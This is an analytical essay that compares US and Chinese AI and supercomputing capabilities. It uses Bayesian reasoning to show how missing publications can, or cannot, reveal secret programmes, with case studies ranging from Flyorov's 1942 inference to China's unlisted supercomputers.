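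A Chinese company could publish the same measurement, but that wouldn't settle the question. Mowshowitz notes that the scores leave out the later stages of training, which account for much of a model's ability. They also depend on which texts a developer uses and how it splits them into pieces, so scores from different companies are hard to compare.

Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China has models it doesn't release, so the real gap between the US and China may be smaller or larger than it looks. Unreleased Chinese models can only make the gap smaller, because a country's best model is at least as good as its best public one. The gap could be larger only if the Americans are holding back more than the Chinese, or if public scores overstate what Chinese models can do.

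Some models are publicly known but restricted, such as a version of GPT-6 Sol for security work that OpenAI offers only to approved customers. The testing company Vals compared it with a DeepSeek model that anyone can download by having both try to break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%. In the harder of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. The restricted model's lead was modest, though two simulated attacks are not much evidence.

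A late release doesn't necessarily mean a company is hiding something. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. Outsiders can't easily tell a finished model that a company is withholding from an unfinished one. The article's headline figure of a nine-month gap is a forecast of what could happen if American companies also stop Chinese ones from copying their models, so it shouldn't be averaged with measurements of the present gap.

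A model built for a military customer might never be released. It would then have no release date to put into the formula, and the public ranking would stay the same however good the model was.

### Why a gap between civilian models says little about armies

A lead in civilian models is a poor measure of military capability, even if the estimate is right. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months almost meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to put AI to use. That doesn't quite follow, because if both armies took exactly three years, the one that started three months ahead would still finish three months ahead.

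A three-month lead in models becomes unimportant when militaries' deployment times differ by much more than three months. Suppose one navy gets a model three months before its rival but needs 36 months to put it on ships, while the rival needs 24. The rival's ships will have the model nine months earlier. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the same publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. A ranking of released models doesn't measure any of these factors.

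Many military tasks also don't need a leading language model. A network that detects submarines in sonar recordings may be small, and its quality depends heavily on the recordings, which navies keep secret. A country could be a year behind a rival in chatbots but ahead in sonar, and nobody outside the two navies would have the data to find out.

A model's nationality doesn't determine which armies can use it. PLA researchers used Meta's Llama despite its licence, and they can download any other open American model, but Congress has banned the Defense Department from using DeepSeek. The highest-ranked model may also be the wrong one for the battlefield. According to The Cipher Brief, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so a unit that loses its connection can't use them. A weaker model that runs on the unit's own computers would keep working.

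The civilian gap matters more in cyber operations, because an attacker can use a language model almost as soon as it comes out. But a model that is behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

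## Can missing publications reveal a secret programme?

When scientists who used to publish suddenly stop, a secret programme is one possible reason. In 1942 a Soviet physicist correctly inferred such a programme from the lack of Western publications on nuclear fission. Analysts have since drawn similar conclusions from other kinds of missing evidence, with much worse results.

### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

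Physicists discovered in late 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split in two and release energy, and at first they published freely about it. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, still relied on many recent papers, mostly from abroad, to argue that the Soviet Union should work on atomic energy for military purposes.

Georgy Flyorov knew this literature well because he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942, while he was a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and had classified their research.

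Flyorov wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume Soviet nuclear research and start building a bomb. According to Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb*, the letter contained few facts, and its main argument was that many eminent Western physicists had stopped publishing, so something suspicious might be going on. Stalin called in a group of distinguished scientists and accused them of neglecting the problem.

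Stalin had been warned before he received the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence discovered the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin did not let his scientists see what the spies had found, so Flyorov had to work out for himself that these efforts existed.

On 28 September 1942 the Soviet leadership ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. A small weapons programme began that winter. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* credits both scientists and intelligence reports with prompting the programme. The authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

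Flyorov's letter probably helped get Stalin's attention, but the spies had much stronger evidence because they had learned about the project itself. Flyorov could not have known from the journals alone how far the Americans had got or whether their approach would work.

What he saw also had innocent explanations. American physicists had not responded to the Soviet discovery that uranium can split on its own, and some people later took this as another sign of a bomb project. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler was a good reason not to respond. The war had also moved many physicists into other military work, such as radar. But the pact doesn't explain why Americans would stop publishing their own fission results, and a general shortage of physicists should have reduced publications in other branches of physics too.

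### How much a silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Applying it to a gap in publications requires three numbers: how likely a secret programme seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the gap would be if there were a programme, and how likely it would be if there were none.

new estimate = (prior × chance of silence with a programme) ÷ (overall chance of silence)

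The overall chance of silence adds up both possibilities:

prior × chance with a programme + (1 − prior) × chance without one

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret programme in some field, then notices that the country publishes little about it. The chance of it publishing so little might be 90% if it has a programme and 60% if it doesn't, since most countries publish little about most subjects. In 1,000 cases like this, 100 countries would have a programme, and 90 of those would publish little. Of the 900 without a programme, 540 would also publish little. Only 90 of the 630 countries that publish little have a programme, so the estimate rises from 10% to about 14%.

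Now suppose several named researchers had been publishing regularly in the field and all stopped within a few months. If the probability of this is 0.9 in a country with a programme and 0.05 in a country without one, it would happen in 90 of the 100 countries with a programme and 45 of the other 900. The estimated probability that a country where this happens has a programme rises to 90 ÷ 135, or about 67%.

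The probability of silence *with* a programme is the same in both examples. They differ in how often silence occurs *without* one, which analysts tend to think about less. To argue that such silence would be rare, an analyst has to know how much the researchers normally publish. The change also has to be abrupt, because interest in a subject often fades over several years, and the analyst has to rule out most of the innocent reasons for stopping. Flyorov was well placed on the first two points because he knew the field and it had been very active shortly before.

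The prior matters just as much. If the analyst had started at 1% instead of 10%, the same sudden stop would have raised the estimate only to about 15%.

Searching widely for silences also produces false alarms. An analyst who monitors 200 research groups, each with a 5% chance of ceasing to publish for innocent reasons in a given year, will find about ten suspicious silences a year even if there are no secret programmes. Flyorov, by contrast, was looking at one field that he already had reason to think was important. His success is little guide to how often the method works, because people would probably have forgotten a lieutenant who made the same argument and was wrong.

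### Team B and the submarine detector

In 1976 the director of the CIA had a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The organisers deliberately chose people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the panel, which had 12 weeks to read the material and write its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976).

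One chapter was about whether the Soviet Union could find American submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The United States relied on these submarines to survive a surprise attack and hit back. The official 1975 estimate was that the Soviets had little potential to detect and track them in the open ocean within ten years.

Team B thought this was far too confident. The Soviets had been spending heavily since the mid-1960s on ways to detect submarines without sound, such as by their wakes or their effect on the Earth's magnetic field. American analysts admitted they knew little about where this research was heading. Given that effort, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems that American intelligence had missed.

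This resembles Flyorov's argument, but the silence he noticed would have been surprising without a bomb project, because physicists would normally have kept publishing. American intelligence was certain to find no genuine deployed detector if the Soviets had no working one, and might have found one if it existed. Failing to find one could therefore lower the estimated likelihood that one existed or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it.

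The large Soviet research effort was a legitimate reason to start with a higher prior. If it justified a 30% chance that a system was in service, and American intelligence would have missed such a system 40% of the time, then the estimate after a search that found nothing should be 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.70), or about 15%. Team B used the research effort to argue that a system should exist by then, and then treated the failure to see one as a hint that it was hidden. A simpler explanation was that the research was hard and hadn't succeeded yet.

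Team B was partly right about the technology. GeoGarage (2017) describes SOKS, a wake detector that the Soviet navy fitted to attack submarines. A declassified CIA report discussed in Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) also mentions circumstantial evidence that some Soviet aircraft had an infrared wake detector, though the censors removed the details. But following a wake is much easier than finding a submarine in an ocean. The CIA thought the Soviets' best option was to find an American submarine by other means and then trail it. In the 1980s many American experts still thought their country's missile submarines were safe for the foreseeable future.

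The panel also had a good point about false confidence. It reported that the chance of a Soviet success was "not zero" and asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists, which was a sensible response to poor information. It had some reason to distrust the official estimates, because a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 had revealed that it was twice as large as American analysts thought.

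National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the Team B exercise mainly for its attack on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that foreign leaders think as one's own do. That warning also applies to missing publications. An American who expects Chinese engineers to publish as often as American ones may mistake a different custom for secrecy. Team B's broader conclusions have held up less well. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes the idea that Soviet missiles could have given Moscow a useful ability to strike first, a danger Team B had stressed.

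Officials at the time were unsure how to judge the report. The CIA's draft memorandum *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) discussed whether to revere it, discard it or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

### Iraq: when finding nothing changed nothing

Before the American and British invasion of Iraq in March 2003, both governments believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. They had reason to suspect him, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived United Nations inspectors in the 1990s. Even Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections in 2002 and 2003, privately suspected that Iraq still had banned items.

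But good information had become scarce after an earlier group of inspectors left in December 1998. In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for ministers, called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy". In the same assessment, the committee said Iraq was clearly still pursuing such weapons and was well practised in deception.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in just under four months. Britain gave them leads on 19 sites, and they followed up just over half of these. At one site they found 223 illegally imported missile engines, and at another some nuclear documents from 1991. They also supervised the destruction of more than 70 missiles that broke the UN's rules. The only chemical munitions they found were a few old, empty ones, and they found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

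In 2004 a British committee of inquiry compared the secret reports with what was by then known. It was surprised that nobody had formally re-evaluated the intelligence as the inspections kept finding so little. Officials seem to have presumed that the intelligence was right, and that the inspectors had missed the weapons because of their own weaknesses and Iraqi concealment.

It was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons, but concealment could only make the inspections less informative. Imagine an official who was 90% sure that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons and thought the inspectors had a 70% chance of finding them if they existed. If the inspectors found nothing, the official should have lowered that 90% estimate to about 73%. An official with less faith in the inspectors should have lowered it by less, but had no reason to raise it.

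Bayes' rule also means that if finding weapons would make the official more confident that they existed, finding none has to make the official less confident. Someone who expects to become more confident whatever the inspectors find is not treating the inspections as evidence. In this example, there is a 63% chance that the inspectors find weapons, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 37% chance that they don't, which would lower it to 73%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates average 90%, where the official started.

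Direct evidence of hiding, such as a credible witness who saw soldiers bury crates before an inspection, would give officials a real reason to discount a failed search. British intelligence received many reports of Iraqi concealment, but more than four-fifths of the influential ones from human sources came from two people. The Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, later had doubts about one of the two.

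The committee found that past underestimates of Iraq's weapons had influenced analysts more than past overestimates had. Analysts also dropped the warnings attached to some worst-case figures as they carried them from one assessment to the next. When Iraq then declared fewer weapons than those figures implied, the declaration looked false, as even an honest one would have.

The committee concluded that before the war Iraq did not have significant stocks, if any, of chemical or biological weapons ready for use, but that it was doing some illicit research and intended to resume its banned programmes when it could. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, noted that the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew a significant proportion of the underlying intelligence in September 2004. It also quoted an American commission, which concluded that US intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost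 all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

### Do few papers mean more secrets?

Murdick and colleagues drew a much more modest inference from missing publications. They suggested that the People's Armed Police keeps a larger fraction of its research private than the Ministry of Public Security does, based on 1,459 AI papers in CNKI from the armed police and 2,452 from the ministry.

The evidence is very weak, because the armed police may simply do less research. If they did about 60% as much AI research as the ministry and disclosed the same share of it, the numbers would be the same. The difference between the two is also long-standing rather than sudden.

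About 21% of the armed police's AI papers were medical, compared with 2% of the ministry's. Without the medical papers, the gap grows, with roughly 1,150 papers from the police and 2,400 from the ministry. This might be because the police keep more of their work secret, or just because the force runs hospitals and has fewer computer scientists.

A drop in publications over time would also be hard to interpret, because the armed police went through their biggest reorganisation in decades in 2017 and 2018. After a reorganisation, researchers can publish under a new employer's name while still working on the same things.

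The armed police's specialism in hiding messages inside images offers a better test. Their researchers wrote 49 papers on this in two groups of studies. The force's engineering university also won five education ministry awards in 2020 for related projects, which suggests that at least some of the work was still fairly public. If those researchers had all stopped publishing in the same year while their university kept hiring in the field, the gap would have been much more like what Flyorov saw.

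### Is there an AI project under Beijing Military City?

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the PLA was building a complex southwest of Beijing. AsiaNews (2025) says the complex covers at least 1,500 acres and may contain bombproof bunkers for China's leaders. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* calls it "Beijing Military City". Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* quotes a former American intelligence official who expected it to replace an older wartime command centre in the hills nearby.

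Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a secret effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a system could match people across most kinds of mental work. Webster argues that the complex is large enough for an enormous data centre and that its status as a military base would explain the heavy security. Some of the construction appears to be underground, where satellites can't see it. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly hide the heat.

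Most of this shows that the site would be suitable for a secret data centre, but it is much weaker evidence that there is one, because a wartime command centre would also be large, guarded and partly underground. Webster's comparison with a data centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana is also misleading. He contrasts the Chinese site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for Meta's campus, but 92 acres is about the floor area of Meta's planned buildings, and the land around them is larger than the Chinese site.

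Webster concedes that his non-specialist review found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the site, but adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of such a programme. That is true, but officials made the same argument about Iraq. If someone thought there was a 2% chance of a secret AI project at the site, and that a search like Webster's would miss it 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 1.6%. His search was probably too limited to lower it much further.

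A secret AGI project in Beijing is conceivable, since the state openly wants the technology. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project for the Communist Party. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, has support from the city and the science ministry. This official backing makes a hidden effort somewhat more plausible, but it also lets China do a lot of this research openly.

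CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found that Chinese scientists were actively publishing on general AI and that this work was most concentrated around Beijing. A big secret project would need some of the same experts. An analyst could test for one by listing these experts and checking who stopped publishing after construction began, who moved to an unknown employer and who kept working as before. Webster's case doesn't include any such disappearances. They would be better evidence than the size of the site, though they would not show which building the missing researchers worked in.

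### Why silence is harder to read in AI

Companies now do much of the leading AI research, and they have their own reasons for keeping it private. iHLS's *China is Global Leader in Major Surveillance Field*, about a CSET study of surveillance research, notes that an analysis of open papers can't account for private corporate work or classified research. A professor who stops publishing may have joined a secret state project or taken a better-paid job at an AI company.

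Researchers also change jobs often. They may become managers or start companies, and then have no time for papers. Others keep publishing, but as technical reports, blog posts or code that a paper database doesn't include.

These possibilities add up quickly. Suppose that over two years an active AI researcher has a 25% chance of joining a secretive company, a 10% chance of moving into management and a 10% chance of switching to outlets that the analyst's database misses. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one happening is about 39%. If that figure replaces the 5% in the earlier example, a sudden stop raises the estimate from 10% to only about 20%, instead of 67%. These percentages are invented, but the true combined chance for AI researchers is surely well above 5%.

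Several researchers stopping at once would be more striking than one, but they may have stopped for the same innocent reason. One start-up can hire five colleagues, and a professor who leaves a university may take a whole team along. Multiplying 39% for each of the five gives less than 1%, which understates the chance of an innocent explanation because it treats their departures as independent.

Researchers can also seem to have stopped publishing because the analyst's database is incomplete. When CNKI closed its theses and conference proceedings to foreign users, an analyst who relied on them would have seen thousands of people seem to stop publishing at the same time. Recent papers can take months to reach a database, so the latest year often appears to have fewer papers than it really did. Comparing the missing researchers with others in neighbouring subjects helps to catch both errors,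 because a fault in the database should affect both groups.

Analysts can partly address this problem by checking what happened to each researcher who stopped publishing. A company website may list a missing professor as its chief scientist, or new code may appear under the professor's name. A job at a company doesn't completely rule out secret government work, because the company may have a state contract. If these searches rule out nearly all the ordinary explanations, the missing publications again provide some evidence of a secret programme.

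A government that knows about Flyorov could also avoid creating a silence by letting its researchers keep publishing minor or older results while they do their main work in secret. If this reduced the chance of a visible stop from 0.9 to 0.3, seeing one would raise the estimate in the original example to 40% instead of 67%. Continued publication would also be less reassuring, since researchers who still appeared in journals might not be free to publish everything.

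## Were past secret programmes visible before they were revealed?

When a secret programme becomes public, analysts can check what outsiders could have known at the time. Egyptian nuclear staff published work on experiments that their government never declared. British cryptographers kept a major discovery secret for 24 years. China's largest supercomputers were missing from the international ranking but appeared in research papers. A secret Chinese chipmaking machine became known when people talked to reporters.

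### Egypt's undeclared experiments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a safeguards agreement, a government declares what nuclear material it has and where it uses it. The Agency compares this declaration with its inspectors' findings and other information it collects. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* lists scientific literature among the Agency's open sources, along with government documents, operators' publications and commercial satellite images. Other states volunteer only a very small part of the Agency's information.

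Suppose a chemist publishes a paper about dissolving irradiated uranium. An analyst at the Agency can note the material, the laboratory and the date, and check whether the government declared them. If it didn't, the Agency looks for other evidence, asks the government to explain, and may send inspectors to take samples. Publications like this are hardest to use when the Agency wants to support a conclusion that a country has *no* undeclared activity. Supporting that conclusion was a main aim of the plans that Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) described for combining the Agency's sources.

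According to the Arms Control Association, the International Atomic Energy Agency began investigating Egypt after finding signs of undeclared nuclear work in open documents by current and former officials of the Egyptian Atomic Energy Authority. The agency raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004, carried out several inspections and reported to its board in February 2005.

According to *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009), the IAEA found that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds and some fuel rods. Egyptian scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium without declaring it, and dissolved the irradiated material in three laboratories. The amounts were small compared with the roughly ten tonnes of natural uranium that one bomb takes by the IAEA's rule of thumb.

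The Agency's 2005 report dated the irradiation experiments to between 1990 and 2003, so the first took place more than a decade before the Agency asked about them. In a press statement, Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations. The Agency circulated the statement at Egypt's request as IAEA's *Communication dated 1 February 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, saw no reason to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded the rules or had a policy of concealment. The publications support his view, since a government that wanted to hide these experiments is unlikely to have let its staff write about them. In the terms used for AI programmes, the work was unreported but probably not concealed.

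The literature also led to only some of the unreported material. After October 2006, Egypt searched the whole country and found more, including items made of depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008, samples from the nuclear site at Inshas contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Egypt thought they had come in on contaminated transport containers, and the Agency had not identified the source. Goldschmidt mainly criticised the Agency for being slow to report these later finds, even to its own board.

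The Agency had a big advantage over anyone who studies military AI, because it could compare the publications with a declaration. An analyst who finds a Chinese paper about drone swarms has no official list of swarm projects to check it against.

### Can a network of papers give early warning?

Reading papers one by one is slow, so researchers have tried to detect nuclear capability from overall publication patterns. In *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment*, Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012) assumed that networks of scientists and their work reflect the capabilities of the countries involved and the relationships between them.

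*Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024), a study listed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, examines the harder problem of how far papers can show that an organisation will acquire a nuclear technology before it does so. Detection usually comes after the fact. The study lists difficulties that also arise in studying the PLA: analysts see only part of the activity, few examples have a known answer, and an organisation may be doing several things at once that look alike in its publications.

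One way to attempt such a forecast is to treat scientists, institutions and subjects as points in a network whose links change from year to year, and train a model to predict the next links. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) applies this method to 531,000 papers related to nuclear non-proliferation from 2015 to 2021. The search terms included "plutonium" and "centrifuge", but also "civil engineer", "radioactive waste" and "international community", so most of the papers presumably have nothing to do with weapons.

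A model like this could become very good at predicting who will publish on what, which is useful for finding experts. That wouldn't make it good at detecting secret programmes, because a laboratory that moves into secret work may publish nothing to check the predictions against. To test the model as a detector, researchers would need many once-secret programmes that are now well documented. For nuclear weapons there are perhaps one or two dozen, spread over 80 years in which publishing habits changed greatly. The method that succeeded in Egypt was much simpler, and relied on people who read particular papers and knew what the government should have declared.

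### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote an internal report arguing that this was unnecessary. The receiver could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep secret another for decrypting them. Ellis didn't know how to build such a system. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973, and soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson found a related method for agreeing on a key.

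Cocks's method needs only two prime numbers. The receiver multiplies them and publishes the result, but keeps the primes secret. With the primes 3 and 5, the published number is 15. To send the message "2", the sender raises 2 to the power of 15, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The receiver uses the primes to work out that the unlocking power is 7. Raising 8 to the power of 7 and dividing by 15 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but splitting the product of two primes hundreds of digits long is extremely hard.

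GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. By then others had reinvented it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a method very close to Cocks's in 1977.

An outside analyst in 1975 would have had almost nothing to find. The discovery took a few pages of mathematics and no special equipment, so GCHQ didn't need to put anything out to tender. Flyorov's method of looking for missing publications would also have failed. Cocks had only just joined GCHQ from university and had never published on cryptography, so nobody expected papers from him. Diffie eventually heard a rumour about Ellis and visited him in 1982, but Ellis told him very little.

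The open literature was a fairly good guide to what was possible, since it caught up with Cocks in about four years, but it didn't show who already knew. GCHQ made little use of the idea at first, partly because the computers of the time were too slow for the calculations, so its lead in research was not a lead in working systems.

### How China's fastest computers left the ranking

The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers has appeared every June and November since 1993. To enter, an operator times a machine on High Performance Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of linear equations. The machine must use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits. The ranking measures speed in exaflops, and one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

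Running the test takes a lot of work. The June 2026 winner, a Chinese machine called LineShine, solved a system of equations with 37.6 million unknowns, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). Solving for *n* unknowns takes about ⅔ × *n*³ calculations, so at LineShine's speed the run must have lasted about four and a half hours, with the machine drawing around 40 megawatts.

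Entering the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers is voluntary, and many American operators don't do it. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built huge AI computers, but most such companies don't compete for a place. It also cites a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, which found that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan, the American government machine that then led the ranking. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence of secrecy in any country.

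China used to participate enthusiastically in the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It first took the top place in 2010, and its Sunway TaihuLight still led it in 2017. The number of Chinese machines then fell from more than 220 in late 2019 to 104 in November 2023. Some of that fall was automatic, because faster machines push older ones off, but Chinese operators were not replacing them on the list.

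Accounts differ on when the submissions stopped. Reuters gives 2023, while Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. Both could be right if operators of slower machines kept submitting until 2023. As of November 2025, the fastest Chinese machine on the list was still below 0.1 exaflops.

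American sanctions are the most likely reason that China stopped claiming supercomputing records. From 2019 the United States added more Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell them American technology. These included the manufacturer Sugon, the Wuxi centre that runs TaihuLight and, from April 2021, the Shenzhen centre that later built LineShine. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. His account is secondhand, but it fits the timing, and it is hard to see why else a country that had built record-breaking machines would stop submitting them.

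### The papers that gave the machines away

The operators stopped submitting results, but the scientists who used the machines kept publishing. Many of them wanted the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for scientific work on supercomputers. Competitors have to report how fast their program ran, and that speed means little unless they also describe the machine.

In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize for a paper on simulating a quantum computer with the "new Sunway" supercomputer, also known as OceanLight, which has never appeared on the TOP500 list. Outsiders therefore learned about OceanLight in the year it went into use for major research. Tianhe-3, from China's National University of Defense Technology, also became known through papers of this kind.

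Later papers are detailed enough to check against one another. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of burning fuel in rocket engines that ran on 98,304 of the new Sunway's nodes (the small computers that make up a supercomputer). The simulation reached 439 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number. The paper gives this as 32.3% of the peak, which implies a peak of about 1,359 petaflops, or 13.8 teraflops per node.

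Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, used the same machine to study how the steel in nuclear reactors ages. They say it has 107,520 nodes and a double-precision peak of 1.5 exaflops. If the chip is equally fast in single and double precision, 107,520 nodes at 13.8 teraflops each would also give about 1.5 exaflops.

TaihuLight achieved 74% of its theoretical peak on the ranking's test. At the same efficiency, the new Sunway would have scored about 1.1 exaflops. Japan's Fugaku led the 2021 rankings with 0.44 exaflops, so the official list probably had the wrong computer in first place.

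The evidence for Tianhe-3 is weaker. Han and colleagues report "more than 110,000 nodes" and a peak of 1.6 exaflops, but 110,000 of its processors at 11.5 teraflops each would provide only 1.27 exaflops. Either the machine has nearly 140,000 nodes or one of the figures is wrong. They used only 8,192 nodes, about 7% of the total, so their experiment doesn't show that the whole machine works. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, ran their program on about nine-tenths of the new Sunway.

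Researchers are still revealing unlisted machines. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), published in April, reports measurements on two exascale machines (computers capable of at least one exaflop), LineShine and the 5,632-node China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it’s China, not the U.S* (2026) lists the world's only five publicly verified exascale computers, and none is named China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer.

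### What outsiders could know about LineShine

On 23 June 2026, LineShine entered the TOP500 ranking in first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) correctly describes it as "previously unlisted", but the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen had been talking publicly about a machine like this for years.

The first plan is at least eight years old, dating from when TaihuLight was still the world's fastest computer. Unlock Blockchain relayed a China Daily story in which one of the centre's officials said the centre would spend about 3 billion yuan on an exascale machine. In April 2021, two weeks after Washington put the centre on the Entity List, a local newspaper reported that it was moving into a new site and would finish a supercomputing system by the end of 2022 (Han, 2021, *Major scientific centers move to Guangming*).

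The centre missed this deadline by about three years. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps detailed public notes on supercomputers, dates the start of construction to November 2022 and the first power-on to December 2025, based on the centre's own website. Dongarra says work on the hardware began in 2023. An analyst who believed the 2021 announcement would have credited China with the machine when construction had only just begun.

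City records showed that the project was still going. The Shenzhen government's *建设工程规划许可证*, a planning permit from June 2023, covers 116,815 square metres of floor space for the centre's "upgrade". The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*, the city's list of major projects for 2026, includes the same upgrade on its first page. Nobody could have worked out the computer's speed from either document. By Dongarra's figures, LineShine occupies 333 square metres, less than 0.3% of the floor space in the permit.

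The technical details came from users. In August 2025, four months before the centre turned on the full machine, Guo and colleagues described adapting their flame program to an "LS" system as well as to Sunway and Fugaku. The LS system was a pilot with 256 nodes and a new chip called the LX2. *Matrix-PIC* (January 2026) describes the pilot more fully, with two LX2 chips in each node and more than 256 cores (separate processing units) in each chip. Both papers could later be connected to LineShine, even without the name, because LineShine runs on the same chip. In August 2025, "LS" would have meant little to most readers.

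By April 2026, an outsider could have predicted the ranking. According to the paper on interatomic potentials, LineShine had 20,480 nodes with two LX2 chips each, and each chip could reach 60.3 teraflops in double precision. Multiplying these gives a peak of 2.47 exaflops. If LineShine had been as efficient on the test as TaihuLight, it would have scored 1.83 exaflops and narrowly beaten El Capitan. At El Capitan's efficiency of 66%, it would have scored 1.63 and come second. The real score was higher because LineShine reached 80% of its peak and the test used 22,680 nodes.

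The centre also announced the machine itself at a conference on 24 April, where director Lu Yutong presented a system with 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets that would sustain more than 2 exaflops. Tom's Hardware's *China announces CPU-only exascale supercomputer with 47,000 homemade processors* called the claims "at best dubious" and said that "the system hasn't been built yet" and was unlikely to be running even in five years. According to Lockwood's dates, the machine had already been on for about four months, and it topped the ranking 60 days later.

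This mistake is understandable. The article relied on a machine translation of Chinese press material, which seems to have mixed up the pilot, the main computer and some supporting servers. Governments also announce many machines that arrive late or never, as Shenzhen did in 2021. But the research paper from that month included measurements from LineShine, and the author could have checked the announcement against it.

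Another article made LineShine look much smaller than it was. In May, TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) put its speed at up to 1.54 exaflops. The headline appears to be missing a digit, since the article gives 40,960 processors with 304 cores each, or 12.45 million cores. Anyone relying on the 1.54 exaflops figure would have expected LineShine to rank second.

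LineShine's users were still publishing in June, the month of the ranking. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026), a paper from that month about tiny magnetic structures, says that the centre had unveiled LineShine in April and describes the layout of its processors, memory and network.

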